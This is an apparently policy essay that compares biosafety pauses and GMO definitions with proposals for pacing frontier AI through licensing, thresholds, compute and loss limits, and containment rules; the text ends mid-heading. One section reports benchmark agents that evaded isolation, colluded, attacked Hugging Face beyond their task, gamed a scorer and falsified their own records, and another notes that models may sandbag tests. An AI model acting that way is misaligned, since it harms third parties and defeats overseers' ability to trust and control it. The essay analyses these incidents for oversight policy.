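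Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

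In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) had already called the arrangement licensing in practice. That seems right. Developers may refuse under the order, but a company that has just watched a competitor lose its two best models for 18 days will think hard before doing so. Not all critics of the June letter objected to government control as such. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the new system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", but noted that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

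| Scheme | Who decides | If nobody decides | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol, seed | Importing government | No shipment, unless the importer chose the other default in writing | Compulsory, except for unconditional approval |
| Protocol, grain | Importing government, under its own law | Neither consent nor refusal | Depends on national law |
| Executive order of 2 June | Developer, after giving the government early access | On paper, the developer may release | Framework unpublished |
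| Commerce letter of 12 June | Commerce Department | Foreigners stay locked out | Letter unpublished; short statement on withdrawal |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Most customers keep waiting | No duty to publish any |

The Commerce letter bound the producer, which the Protocol can't do. Other governments had no say in when their citizens lost or regained access to the models. But the letter only controlled who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic's American staff from running them, so it paused access rather than development.

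### When silence becomes a ban

If silence is not consent, a regulator can block a product indefinitely without ever deciding to ban it, as happened to the maize company in the example. For AI, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to keep a developer from earning revenue can extract concessions, including ones that restrict free speech. Silence makes this easier because, without a formal refusal, officials don't have to give a reason that a court could examine.

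The usual reply, which is convincing for seed, is that treating silence as consent would be worse. Exporters could then win approvals by submitting applications faster than a small ministry could read them. In the 2020 review by the Convention on Biological Diversity, only 20% of African members that answered said they had enough biosafety staff. A wrong approval may also put a plant into the wild permanently, whereas an exporter who is wrongly refused loses some seasons of sales.

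For AI, whether a regulator's silence counts as consent should depend on whether the release can be undone. Nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its file, so silence should then mean no. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did within a day. Letting such a release go ahead when the review deadline passes is easier to defend, provided that the government can still suspend the model later, although a suspension may come too late to prevent damage.

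The deadline would have to be shorter too. A seed company can sell the same variety for years, but a frontier model could lose much of its commercial value in 270 days as competitors release better ones. A review that takes weeks is only realistic if evaluators are in place and have access to the model before the developer asks to release it.

A regulator could prevent an indefinite wait without treating silence as consent. If the deadline passed without a decision, the case would go automatically to a second body, which would have to decide by a fixed date and publish its reasons. The Protocol has no such step. Anthropic also had no published deadline to rely on in June, and the wait ended after 18 days because the Commerce Department chose to end it.

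## What sets off a pause

European law lets a government ban an authorised genetically modified crop when new evidence shows it is dangerous, but the best-known pauses on modified organisms began in other ways. EU ministers stopped new approvals in 1999 after a food scandal unrelated to genetic modification. An Indian minister overruled his own regulator in 2010 after a round of public hearings. Kenya's cabinet banned genetically modified imports in 2012 because of one study on rats.

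### Europe's written trigger

The EU authorises GMOs for all its members together. A member that still objects can adopt a safeguard measure, which is a national ban justified by new evidence of risk. The 1990 version of the rule required only a justifiable reason to believe that the product posed a risk to health or the environment, according to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper written for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop.

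Its 2001 replacement, Article 23 of the directive on releasing GMOs, is stricter. A government can ban an approved GMO product only provisionally, and it needs "detailed grounds" based on information that has appeared since the approval or on new scientific knowledge that changes how experts read the old information. The government must send its reasons to the European Commission, and the EU then has 60 days to decide what happens to the ban, not counting time spent waiting for scientific advice or for ministers to act.

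A separate 2003 regulation on modified food and feed sets a higher bar. Its Article 34 requires it to be "evident" that a product is likely to pose a "serious" risk. The EU's highest court explained what those words mean in a case about three Italian farmers.

The EU authorised MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, in 1998. In April 2013 Italy asked the European Commission for an emergency ban on growing it and sent studies by two Italian research institutes. The Commission saw no urgency, but asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to examine the studies. Italy banned the maize in July without waiting for EFSA's findings, and in September EFSA reported that the studies contained no new evidence to justify a ban. Italian prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers with growing the maize anyway, and the farmers replied that the ban was illegal.

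The Court of Justice largely supported their reading of the law in *Fidenato and Others* (2017). A government can't use Article 34 on the basis of the precautionary principle alone. It must show, with new evidence from reliable data rather than an untested hypothesis, a significant risk that clearly endangers health or the environment. The judges sensibly required more than the general precautionary rule in food law does, because that rule also covers products nobody has assessed, whereas MON 810 had already passed an assessment.

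However, the same judgment allows a government to keep its ban until the EU decides otherwise, and the EU had made no decision. The Commission had told the responsible committee about Italy's ban but never sent it a draft decision. In the meantime, only national courts could review the ban and strike it down if it didn't meet the conditions of Article 34.

When Hungary banned the same maize in January 2005, EFSA found no new evidence in the file, as with Italy's ban, according to Parltrack, a database of European Parliament procedures. That June, EU environment ministers opposed a proposal to make another country lift its ban on MON 810. A written trigger is of limited use if the people who enforce it are reluctant to do so.

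In 2015 the EU stopped requiring a scientific reason for every national ban on growing an authorised crop. *Directive (EU) 2015/412 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) lets member states forbid cultivation on grounds such as land use, social and economic effects or public policy. Its preamble acknowledges that national concerns "do not only relate to" safety. Member states still can't use the directive to block imports.

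### How the EU moratorium began

In June 1996 France was the only EU member to support the approval of Bt176, an insect-resistant maize from the company that became Novartis. By June 1999 it was leading the effort to stop all new approvals. Marris (2000), in *Swings and roundabouts*, attributes the reversal to a public controversy that French governments largely fuelled themselves.

In March 1996 the British health minister announced that mad cow disease might well have passed to humans. That November the first cargoes of American modified soya arrived in Europe without labels, and the French newspaper Libération ran a front page warning of "mad soya". Scientists complained, correctly, that the two were biologically unrelated. But people in focus groups connected them because mad cow disease had taught them that experts can't foresee every harm, that economic interests come before safety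 when the facts are uncertain, and that officials act late even when evidence is building up. They expected the same with modified food.

In February 1997 French Prime Minister Alain Juppé refused to let farmers grow Bt176 maize, eight days after his agriculture minister had approved its sale, and never gave an official reason. The chairman of the government's scientific committee resigned the next day. Juppé's successor, Lionel Jospin, allowed cultivation that November, but France's highest administrative court suspended the permission in September 1998. By then, a panel of 15 citizens convened by parliament's technology office had asked for reliable labelling and new liability laws, and some of its members wanted a moratorium until those were in place.

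On 13 June 1999 the French Greens, who were part of Jospin's coalition, won 10% of the vote in the European elections. This strengthened their leader, environment minister Dominique Voynet, and less than two weeks later France asked the other EU environment ministers for a moratorium on new authorisations of genetically modified products. The Independent reported that the ministers rejected a formal moratorium after Britain objected that it would be illegal. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg then declared that they would "take steps" to have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling these products and tracing them through the food chain.

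The declaration had no legal force and mentioned no study or accident. It cited the need to tighten the rules and "restore public and market confidence". It worked because the five countries had enough votes to block new approvals in the council of ministers. The Commission could still have overruled them, as it had overruled 13 of the 15 members in December 1996 to approve Bt176. CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* reported that the Commission opposed a general suspension, but the Commission didn't use this power. Approvals had already stopped before the declaration, and by September 2000 the EU had gone more than two years without approving a new modified seed.

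Seven more countries signed a second declaration, which set a different condition for ending the pause. eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary document, contains both texts. The seven took the strong form of precaution and intended to authorise nothing "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on health or the environment. The five had chosen a condition that anyone could check, the EU's adoption of rules on labelling and tracing.

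### India and Kenya

India's pause covered one vegetable, brinjal (aubergine), which the seed company Mahyco had modified to resist insects. The national regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, approved the modified crop in October 2009 but left the final decision to the government. Environment minister Jairam Ramesh held public hearings in seven cities and announced a moratorium on 9 February 2010.

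Ramesh had no new finding of harm. In his written decision, he cited disagreement among scientists, the lack of safety tests independent of the company, and opposition or caution from every state government that had replied to him. He also saw no urgent need for the crop. His legal position was stronger than the five European governments' because the committee worked under India's Environment (Protection) Act, which gives the central government broad powers.

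The moratorium was to last until independent studies had established the crop's safety to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals. A regulator can specify which studies it wants, but Ramesh didn't say how anyone would determine whether the public was satisfied.

Kenya's ban is the case in which a piece of evidence was the main trigger. In September 2012 a French team published a study reporting tumours in rats fed genetically modified maize. The journal retracted the study a year later. On 8 November 2012 Kenya's cabinet, under President Mwai Kibaki, banned imports of genetically modified food. Kenya had passed a Biosafety Act in 2009 and had a National Biosafety Authority to judge such questions, but the cabinet acted by directive without consulting it. The ban was to remain until there was enough information to show that modified food was no danger to public health. The cabinet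 didn't say how much information would be enough or who would decide.

### How much politics explains

Three famous cases show that a government can start a broad pause without any measured threshold, though they can't show how often pauses start for political reasons. Governments also started pauses under safeguard clauses, in Austria, Italy and Luxembourg in 1997 and in France in 1998, but each of those bans covered only one or two crops in one country. Governments sometimes used the clauses on grounds the clauses didn't cover, as in Hungary and Italy.

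A scare doesn't explain everything either. Britain had the worst outbreak of mad cow disease, yet it argued against a formal moratorium and was one of only three EU members to sign neither declaration. France also had a Green minister with a recent election success. Shops also began to act before ministers did. Murphy and Levidow, in *Introduction*, describe large retailers removing modified ingredients from their own brands because of the protests, and politicians then imposing the moratorium "in an effort to regain control".

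The governments also weren't necessarily irrational, because people who distrust the body that judges the evidence won't be reassured by more evidence from it. Several European demands, such as labels and tracing, were about who could find out what, and a government could grant them without settling whether the crops were harmful.

Campaigners who want to pause AI mostly lack the conditions that helped the European protests. European campaigners had allies in office and could lobby many national governments, any of which could ban a crop by itself. Supermarkets could drop modified soya at little cost because ordinary soya was available. A business that relies on a frontier model has no easy substitute, and a national ban on using a model wouldn't stop its developer from training the next one. A pause on training could still start suddenly, because it needs the agreement of very few people.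 The American export controls of June 2026, which began with one letter from the Commerce Department, resemble Ramesh's decision more than the European campaign.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies have tried to define in writing what would trigger a pause. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer must act, for example when a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The evaluation group METR compared 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had thresholds but no halting condition, and NVIDIA had a halting condition but no thresholds.

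When a model crosses a threshold, the company normally has to add safeguards, and it pauses only if they aren't good enough. Of the two levels in OpenAI's framework, "High" requires adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical" requires them during development as well. In its framework, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and the company can't reduce the risk.

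These thresholds depend a lot on judgement. Anthropic's threshold for weapons refers to a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, and Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds because the science is young. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical scores. Each of these companies sets its own threshold and decides what to do about the result, and all 12 frameworks allow for their own revision. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which makes a broken promise easier to spot but leaves the choice of threshold to the developer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. This is useful because it stops a company from waiting for a result before deciding what would count as alarming.

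### Coordinated pausing

A company framework stops one company. In September 2023, when the first such framework had only just appeared, Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to stop several. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and does the same with similar models.
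3. The other developers receive notice and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would also stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models already on the market. They can restrict access only if nobody has published the models' files. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the pause: a voluntary one that relies on public pressure, an agreement among developers, one in which a single auditor tests everyone's models, and a legal duty. They warn that an agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law.

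The scheme is much more precise about which activities stop than about what triggers the pause. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing a test, and call this one of the most difficult parts of the design. The threshold has to be high, because stopping a whole industry is drastic, but if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass. Alaga and Schuett also don't define a "similar" model, and a company whose competitor's model had just failed a test would have a strong incentive to argue that its own was different.

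### The Hugging Face attack

A major AI incident in 2026 happened during the kind of test whose results are supposed to trigger a pause. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

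Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of faults in the benchmark. They began looking for a general way to cheat the automatic scorer, and some handed out work to others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which started on 11 July. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Some also altered the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

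METR's evidence is good but incomplete. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were too many and too long to read in full, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted.

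One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI paused training because of the breach, not because of a test score. The big biosafety pauses were also responses to events. Amodei wrote in September that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. Alaga and Schuett's third step would have made that a duty, but no agreement obliged OpenAI's competitors to stop in July.

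### The Commission's powers over AI models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the developers of the most advanced models. It can demand information and access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

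Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission may require measures against a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a risk to the EU as a whole. This standard looks easier to meet than the "evident" risk in *Fidenato*, since a concern can be well founded before the danger is plain. The Hugging Face attack would probably count, because it happened and METR documented it. A court might be more suspicious of Amodei's forecast of a far larger attack within a year, because it is an extrapolation. Article 93 sets no separate threshold for restricting or withdrawing a model, only the general condition that the step be "necessary and appropriate".

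According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, if the European Commission first opens a formal dialogue and the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A negotiated pause is therefore possible, but the power to restrict or withdraw a model, like other controls on market access, doesn't cover training or internal use.

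### Should the trigger be fixed in advance?

There are good reasons to set the threshold in advance. Developers may agree to it more readily while nobody knows whose model will cross it first. With a written threshold, a company also knows what it must fix to resume work. In June, the public could not learn this from the Commerce Department's letter, which was unpublished. Setting the threshold in advance also saves time. The agents on the ExploitGym benchmark went from their first message to attacking another company in about three days, while the European ministers took more than two and a half years from the first cargoes of modified soya to their declaration.

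The main objection to thresholds is that people can write them only for dangers they have thought of. Most company frameworks cover weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Hacking was on the list, but the July attack alarmed Amodei because so many agents worked together and sacrificed their own results for the group. METR found that together they achieved things that none could have managed alone. A test that gives one agent one task would have missed this. A threshold is also only as reliable as the measurement behind it, and these agents falsified records in an attempt to corrupt that measurement.

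This is a strong objection to relying on thresholds alone, but not to having them. A workable arrangement would use fixed thresholds for known dangers and give an authority emergency power to order a pause for any others. The authority would then have to publish its evidence and confirm or lift the pause by a deadline. The EU's safeguard clause was meant to work roughly like this. It failed in the Italian case because the Commission could leave the matter undecided while the ban stayed in place. Automatically referring an overdue case to a second body, as happens with overdue decisions on consent, would close that gap.

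## Defining what is restricted

A pause needs a definition of what must stop, and new technology can make that definition outdated within a few years. The Protocol defines modified organisms mostly by how people make them, which worked well until gene editing arrived. Anyone who wants to pace AI has a similar choice, and could limit models by the computing used to build them, by how well they predict text, or by what they can do.

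### The Protocol's two-part test

The Cartagena Protocol defines a living modified organism (LMO) as a living organism with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. Under Article 3, modern biotechnology covers "in vitro nucleic acid techniques" (handling DNA or RNA outside a living organism) and the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. These techniques count only if they overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination and aren't used in traditional breeding.

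A soybean with a bacterial gene meets both conditions. Breeders have produced other new varieties by exposing seeds to radiation and keeping the useful mutants. Those plants are genetically new too, but radiation isn't a listed technique, so they aren't LMOs, no matter how unusual their traits are.

Some exclusions are broader than others. The Protocol doesn't apply at all to the movement of medicines for people, provided that another international agreement or organisation deals with them. LMOs in transit or for contained use are exempt only from the advance informed agreement procedure. A country can still regulate what crosses its territory, demand a risk assessment before import and set its own standards for contained use. In each case the drafters assumed that something else would control the risk, such as a medicines regulator or laboratory containment.

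### Process or trait

The EU also regulates by process. Its law defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination.

Canada regulates by trait. Its food inspection agency assesses "plants with novel traits", meaning those with a trait that is new to the species in Canada and could affect the environment, whatever method the breeder used. The agency assessed canola with a bacterial gene and also canola that tolerates a herbicide because of a chemically induced mutation, although EU law exempts the latter.

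The Canadian approach makes more sense biologically, because a crop's effect on its wild relatives depends on its traits. But it is harder to apply. Breeders know which technique they used, but whether a trait is novel is a matter of judgement, and in Canada the breeder makes that judgement first. Technique was a decent proxy for trait as long as few techniques could make such changes and nearly every product contained foreign DNA.

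### How gene editing outran the definition

In 2012 researchers showed that the bacterial system CRISPR-Cas9 could cut DNA at a chosen point. When a cell repairs the cut, it often deletes or changes a few letters of the genetic code. A plant edited this way may contain no foreign DNA, and the same change could have arisen by chance in a field. A laboratory that finds the change often can't tell what caused it, so a rule that restricts plants by how they were made is difficult to enforce.

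It is also unclear whether such a plant is an LMO. The breeder probably used an in vitro nucleic acid technique. But it is debatable whether deleting one DNA letter makes a "novel combination", or whether a change that could have occurred naturally overcomes a natural barrier.

The EU's 2001 directive on GMOs exempts mutagenesis, the deliberate causing of mutations. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, argued in court that this exemption should not cover newer mutagenesis techniques, and the Court of Justice agreed in July 2018 (case C-528/16). It held that all organisms produced by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record. It reasoned that the newer methods might carry risks like those of inserting foreign genes, so exempting them would undermine the directive's precautionary purpose.

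The ruling was a reasonable reading of the directive, but it had the odd result that a plant with a single chosen change needs full GMO authorisation while one with thousands of random mutations from radiation is exempt.

In July 2023, the European Commission proposed a regulation that divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and are exempt from most GMO rules. In the Commission's draft, a category 1 plant could differ from its parent by at most 20 changes. Each change could insert or replace up to 20 letters of DNA, or delete any number. Longer insertions were allowed if breeders could have obtained the same sequence by crossing. All other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2 and still need authorisation.

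Anyone with the plant's sequence can check these numbers, but they are a poor measure of harm. Changing a single DNA letter can make a crop tolerate a herbicide. The European Parliament and the member states therefore added a trait test to the process rule when they agreed on a text in December 2025. It excludes herbicide-tolerant plants, and plants that make a known insecticide, from category 1 however few changes they have. The agreement left the formal votes for 2026 and included a two-year transition, so the new rules can't apply before 2028, and the Court's 2018 ruling governs until they do.

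### Training compute

The simplest process measure for AI is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

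Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add an equally capable model that falls below the threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later stages of training. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and California's in about 116. Both laws use the thresholds to decide which developers have duties such as testing and reporting, and neither forbids a larger training run. A moratorium could use the same kind of threshold to forbid training runs above it.

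On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, repeated this in an essay the same day. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed far more. If the count includes every stage of training, most of the 2026 models aren't frontier models under California's definition.

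Compute thresholds have the same problem as the gene-editing definitions. Legislators set them when only enormous training runs produced the most capable models, and developers then found ways to get more from each operation. A lower threshold would help for a while, but it would also catch more harmless models. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model's total may not include the large model's compute.

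Compute still has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training starts. A regulator could also limit the total compute a company uses for AI research, instead of the compute used to train any one model. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), prefers caps on compute because he thinks slowing AI research itself is what matters. A cap on the total would still allow efficiency gains, but it would slow the experiments that produce them.

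### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, is a measure closer to ability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models (Pachocki, 2026).

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. To measure loss after pretraining, researchers take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, calculate −ln p, and average the results. Perplexity is e raised to that average. The charts in the debate show log-perplexity, which equals the loss.

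overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the right next token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. Small differences in loss can go with very large differences in ability.

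Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. He admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them. He therefore proposes that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Such limits avoid a weakness of capability thresholds, which people can write only for dangers they have already thought of.

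The limit might have to come soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

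The new rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI concedes its sample was small. With so few models since February, it is hard to tell whether the new rate is a temporary burst or a trend.

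A limit that applies to all developers also needs a common scale. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. A model that splits the passage into 120 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0, while one that splits it into 150 has a loss per token of 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. Dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens would solve this. OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment was easy and that the post wasn't a specific proposal.

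### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

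| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

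Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to manipulate, because a developer can change its training methods to make the loss worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue unintended goals. As evidence, he says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises), and that flaws in some of them seem to have contributed to recent incidents (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) discusses another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

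In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss, using 19 reasoning models whose files anyone can download. At a fixed loss, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same held at the leading companies, a limit could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. The effect would probably be smaller, since companies would move staff and computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to closed models. The result did not depend on whether he measured loss on code or on web text, which makes OpenAI's use of its own code less worrying.

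### Gaming the limit, and whether it matters

A developer could game a limit based on loss by making a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, its loss would be infinite, although it could be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give this crude example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and expect subtler versions. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

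An honest developer might train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, for good technical reasons. The loss would then measure something different, and an auditor might find it hard to tell whether the developer had gamed the limit.

Larsen and colleagues also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the limit. Unless the limit also covers research into training methods, unused improvements would accumulate and create an overhang.

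They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki named no such party. They argue that a flawed standard would slow things down somewhat and that developers could then improve it. This is persuasive as long as nobody mistakes a limit on pretraining for a limit on AI. The EU's rules on modified plants also had gaps from the start, but changing them in response to CRISPR has taken well over a decade. If companies maintained the standard themselves, they could change it faster, including by weakening it.

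### Measured capabilities

Capability limits are the counterpart of Canada's trait rule. They restrict a model because of what it can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a capability test might work for biological weapons. Evaluators would ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with a model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

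Tests like this are slow, and developers need a working model before they can run them. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that policymakers expected them to play. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that skills relevant to AI research, the ability that matters most to a pause, are increasingly difficult to measure. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly.

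| Measure | Ease of measurement | Closeness to danger | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy, and possible before training starts | Distant, because better methods get more from the same compute | Moderate: developers can use more efficient methods or learn from a larger model's output |
| Pretraining loss | Easy inside one company; comparison needs a shared dataset and an adjustment for tokens | Closer, but blind to reinforcement learning | Easy, unless auditors inspect code and data |
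| Measured capabilities | Hard, slow and mostly possible only after training | Closest, for the dangers that somebody tests | Fairly easy if the developer runs the tests; harder with outside evaluators |

No single measure does well in every column, so a sensible pause would combine them. Compute could determine which training runs developers must report to a regulator. A sudden fall in loss could prompt a closer look before later training begins. The restriction would depend mainly on measured capabilities, with a loss limit as a backstop for dangers nobody has thought to test for. Kaplan similarly proposes tracking loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

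### What "contained use" would mean for a model

All three measures apply to models, but a pause must also specify which uses of a model it covers. Developers would have a strong incentive to seek an exemption for models they use only internally, like the Protocol's exemption for contained use.

The Protocol's definition is demanding because the safeguards must limit both the organism's contact with the outside world and its impact on it. For a modified mouse these are nearly the same, because a mouse that never leaves the laboratory has little effect outside it. But a company can keep an AI model's file on its own secure servers while the model affects the outside world by writing code for products, searching the internet and helping to train its successor.

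A definition that fits AI would therefore have to restrict a model's connections and tasks as well as where its file is stored. A model would count as contained only if it could reach outside systems solely through monitored channels and did no work on more capable models beyond an agreed limit. Much of today's internal use would fail this test, since speeding up research is one of the main reasons to keep a model in-house. Exempting that use would also exempt AI that improves itself without human oversight, which is what Kaplan most wants to prevent.

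Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some of the measurements that such a definition would need: the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who are to monitor these figures.

Giving evaluators access to evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone else can see it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep it from competitors, and arguably from the public, but not from a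 regulator that has to decide whether a model is contained.

Under the Cartagena Protocol, a shipment qualifies for the contained-use exemption only if the work follows the importing country's standards, so a laboratory can't write its own definition of containment. The equivalent for AI would be a containment standard set by government, and the pause would cover any internal model that failed to meet it.

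## The risk assessment annex and what an AI version would need

Before a government can set a containment standard for a model or decide that a pause may end, someone has to assess the risk. The Protocol's two-page Annex III describes how to do this for an LMO, and most of its steps would work for a frontier model. But the annex assumes that the subject of a test behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which is safe to assume about plants but no longer about AI.

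### The principles and the six steps

Annex III, in the Centre for International Law's unofficial text of the treaty, begins with general principles. Risk assessment should be scientifically sound and transparent. Assessors should work case by case, because the information they need depends on the organism, its intended use and where it will probably end up. They should also compare the LMO with its unmodified parent. Ordinary maize also affects the fields around it, so an assessment of modified maize should count only the effects that differ.

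Under another principle, a lack of knowledge or consensus "should not necessarily be interpreted" as showing a particular level of risk, no risk or an acceptable risk. So neither a company arguing that a crop is safe nor an opponent arguing that it is dangerous can rely on a lack of proof to the contrary.

The assessment itself has six steps:

1. Identify the organism's new characteristics that could cause harm.
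2. Evaluate how likely each harm is, given how exposed the environment will be.
3. Evaluate the consequences if the harm happens.
4. Combine likelihood and consequences into an estimate of the overall risk.
5. Recommend whether the risk is acceptable or manageable, and how to manage it.
6. Where uncertainty remains, ask for specific information, manage the risk or monitor the organism after release.

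The annex gives no formula for the fourth step and no definition of "acceptable" for the fifth.

### Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape

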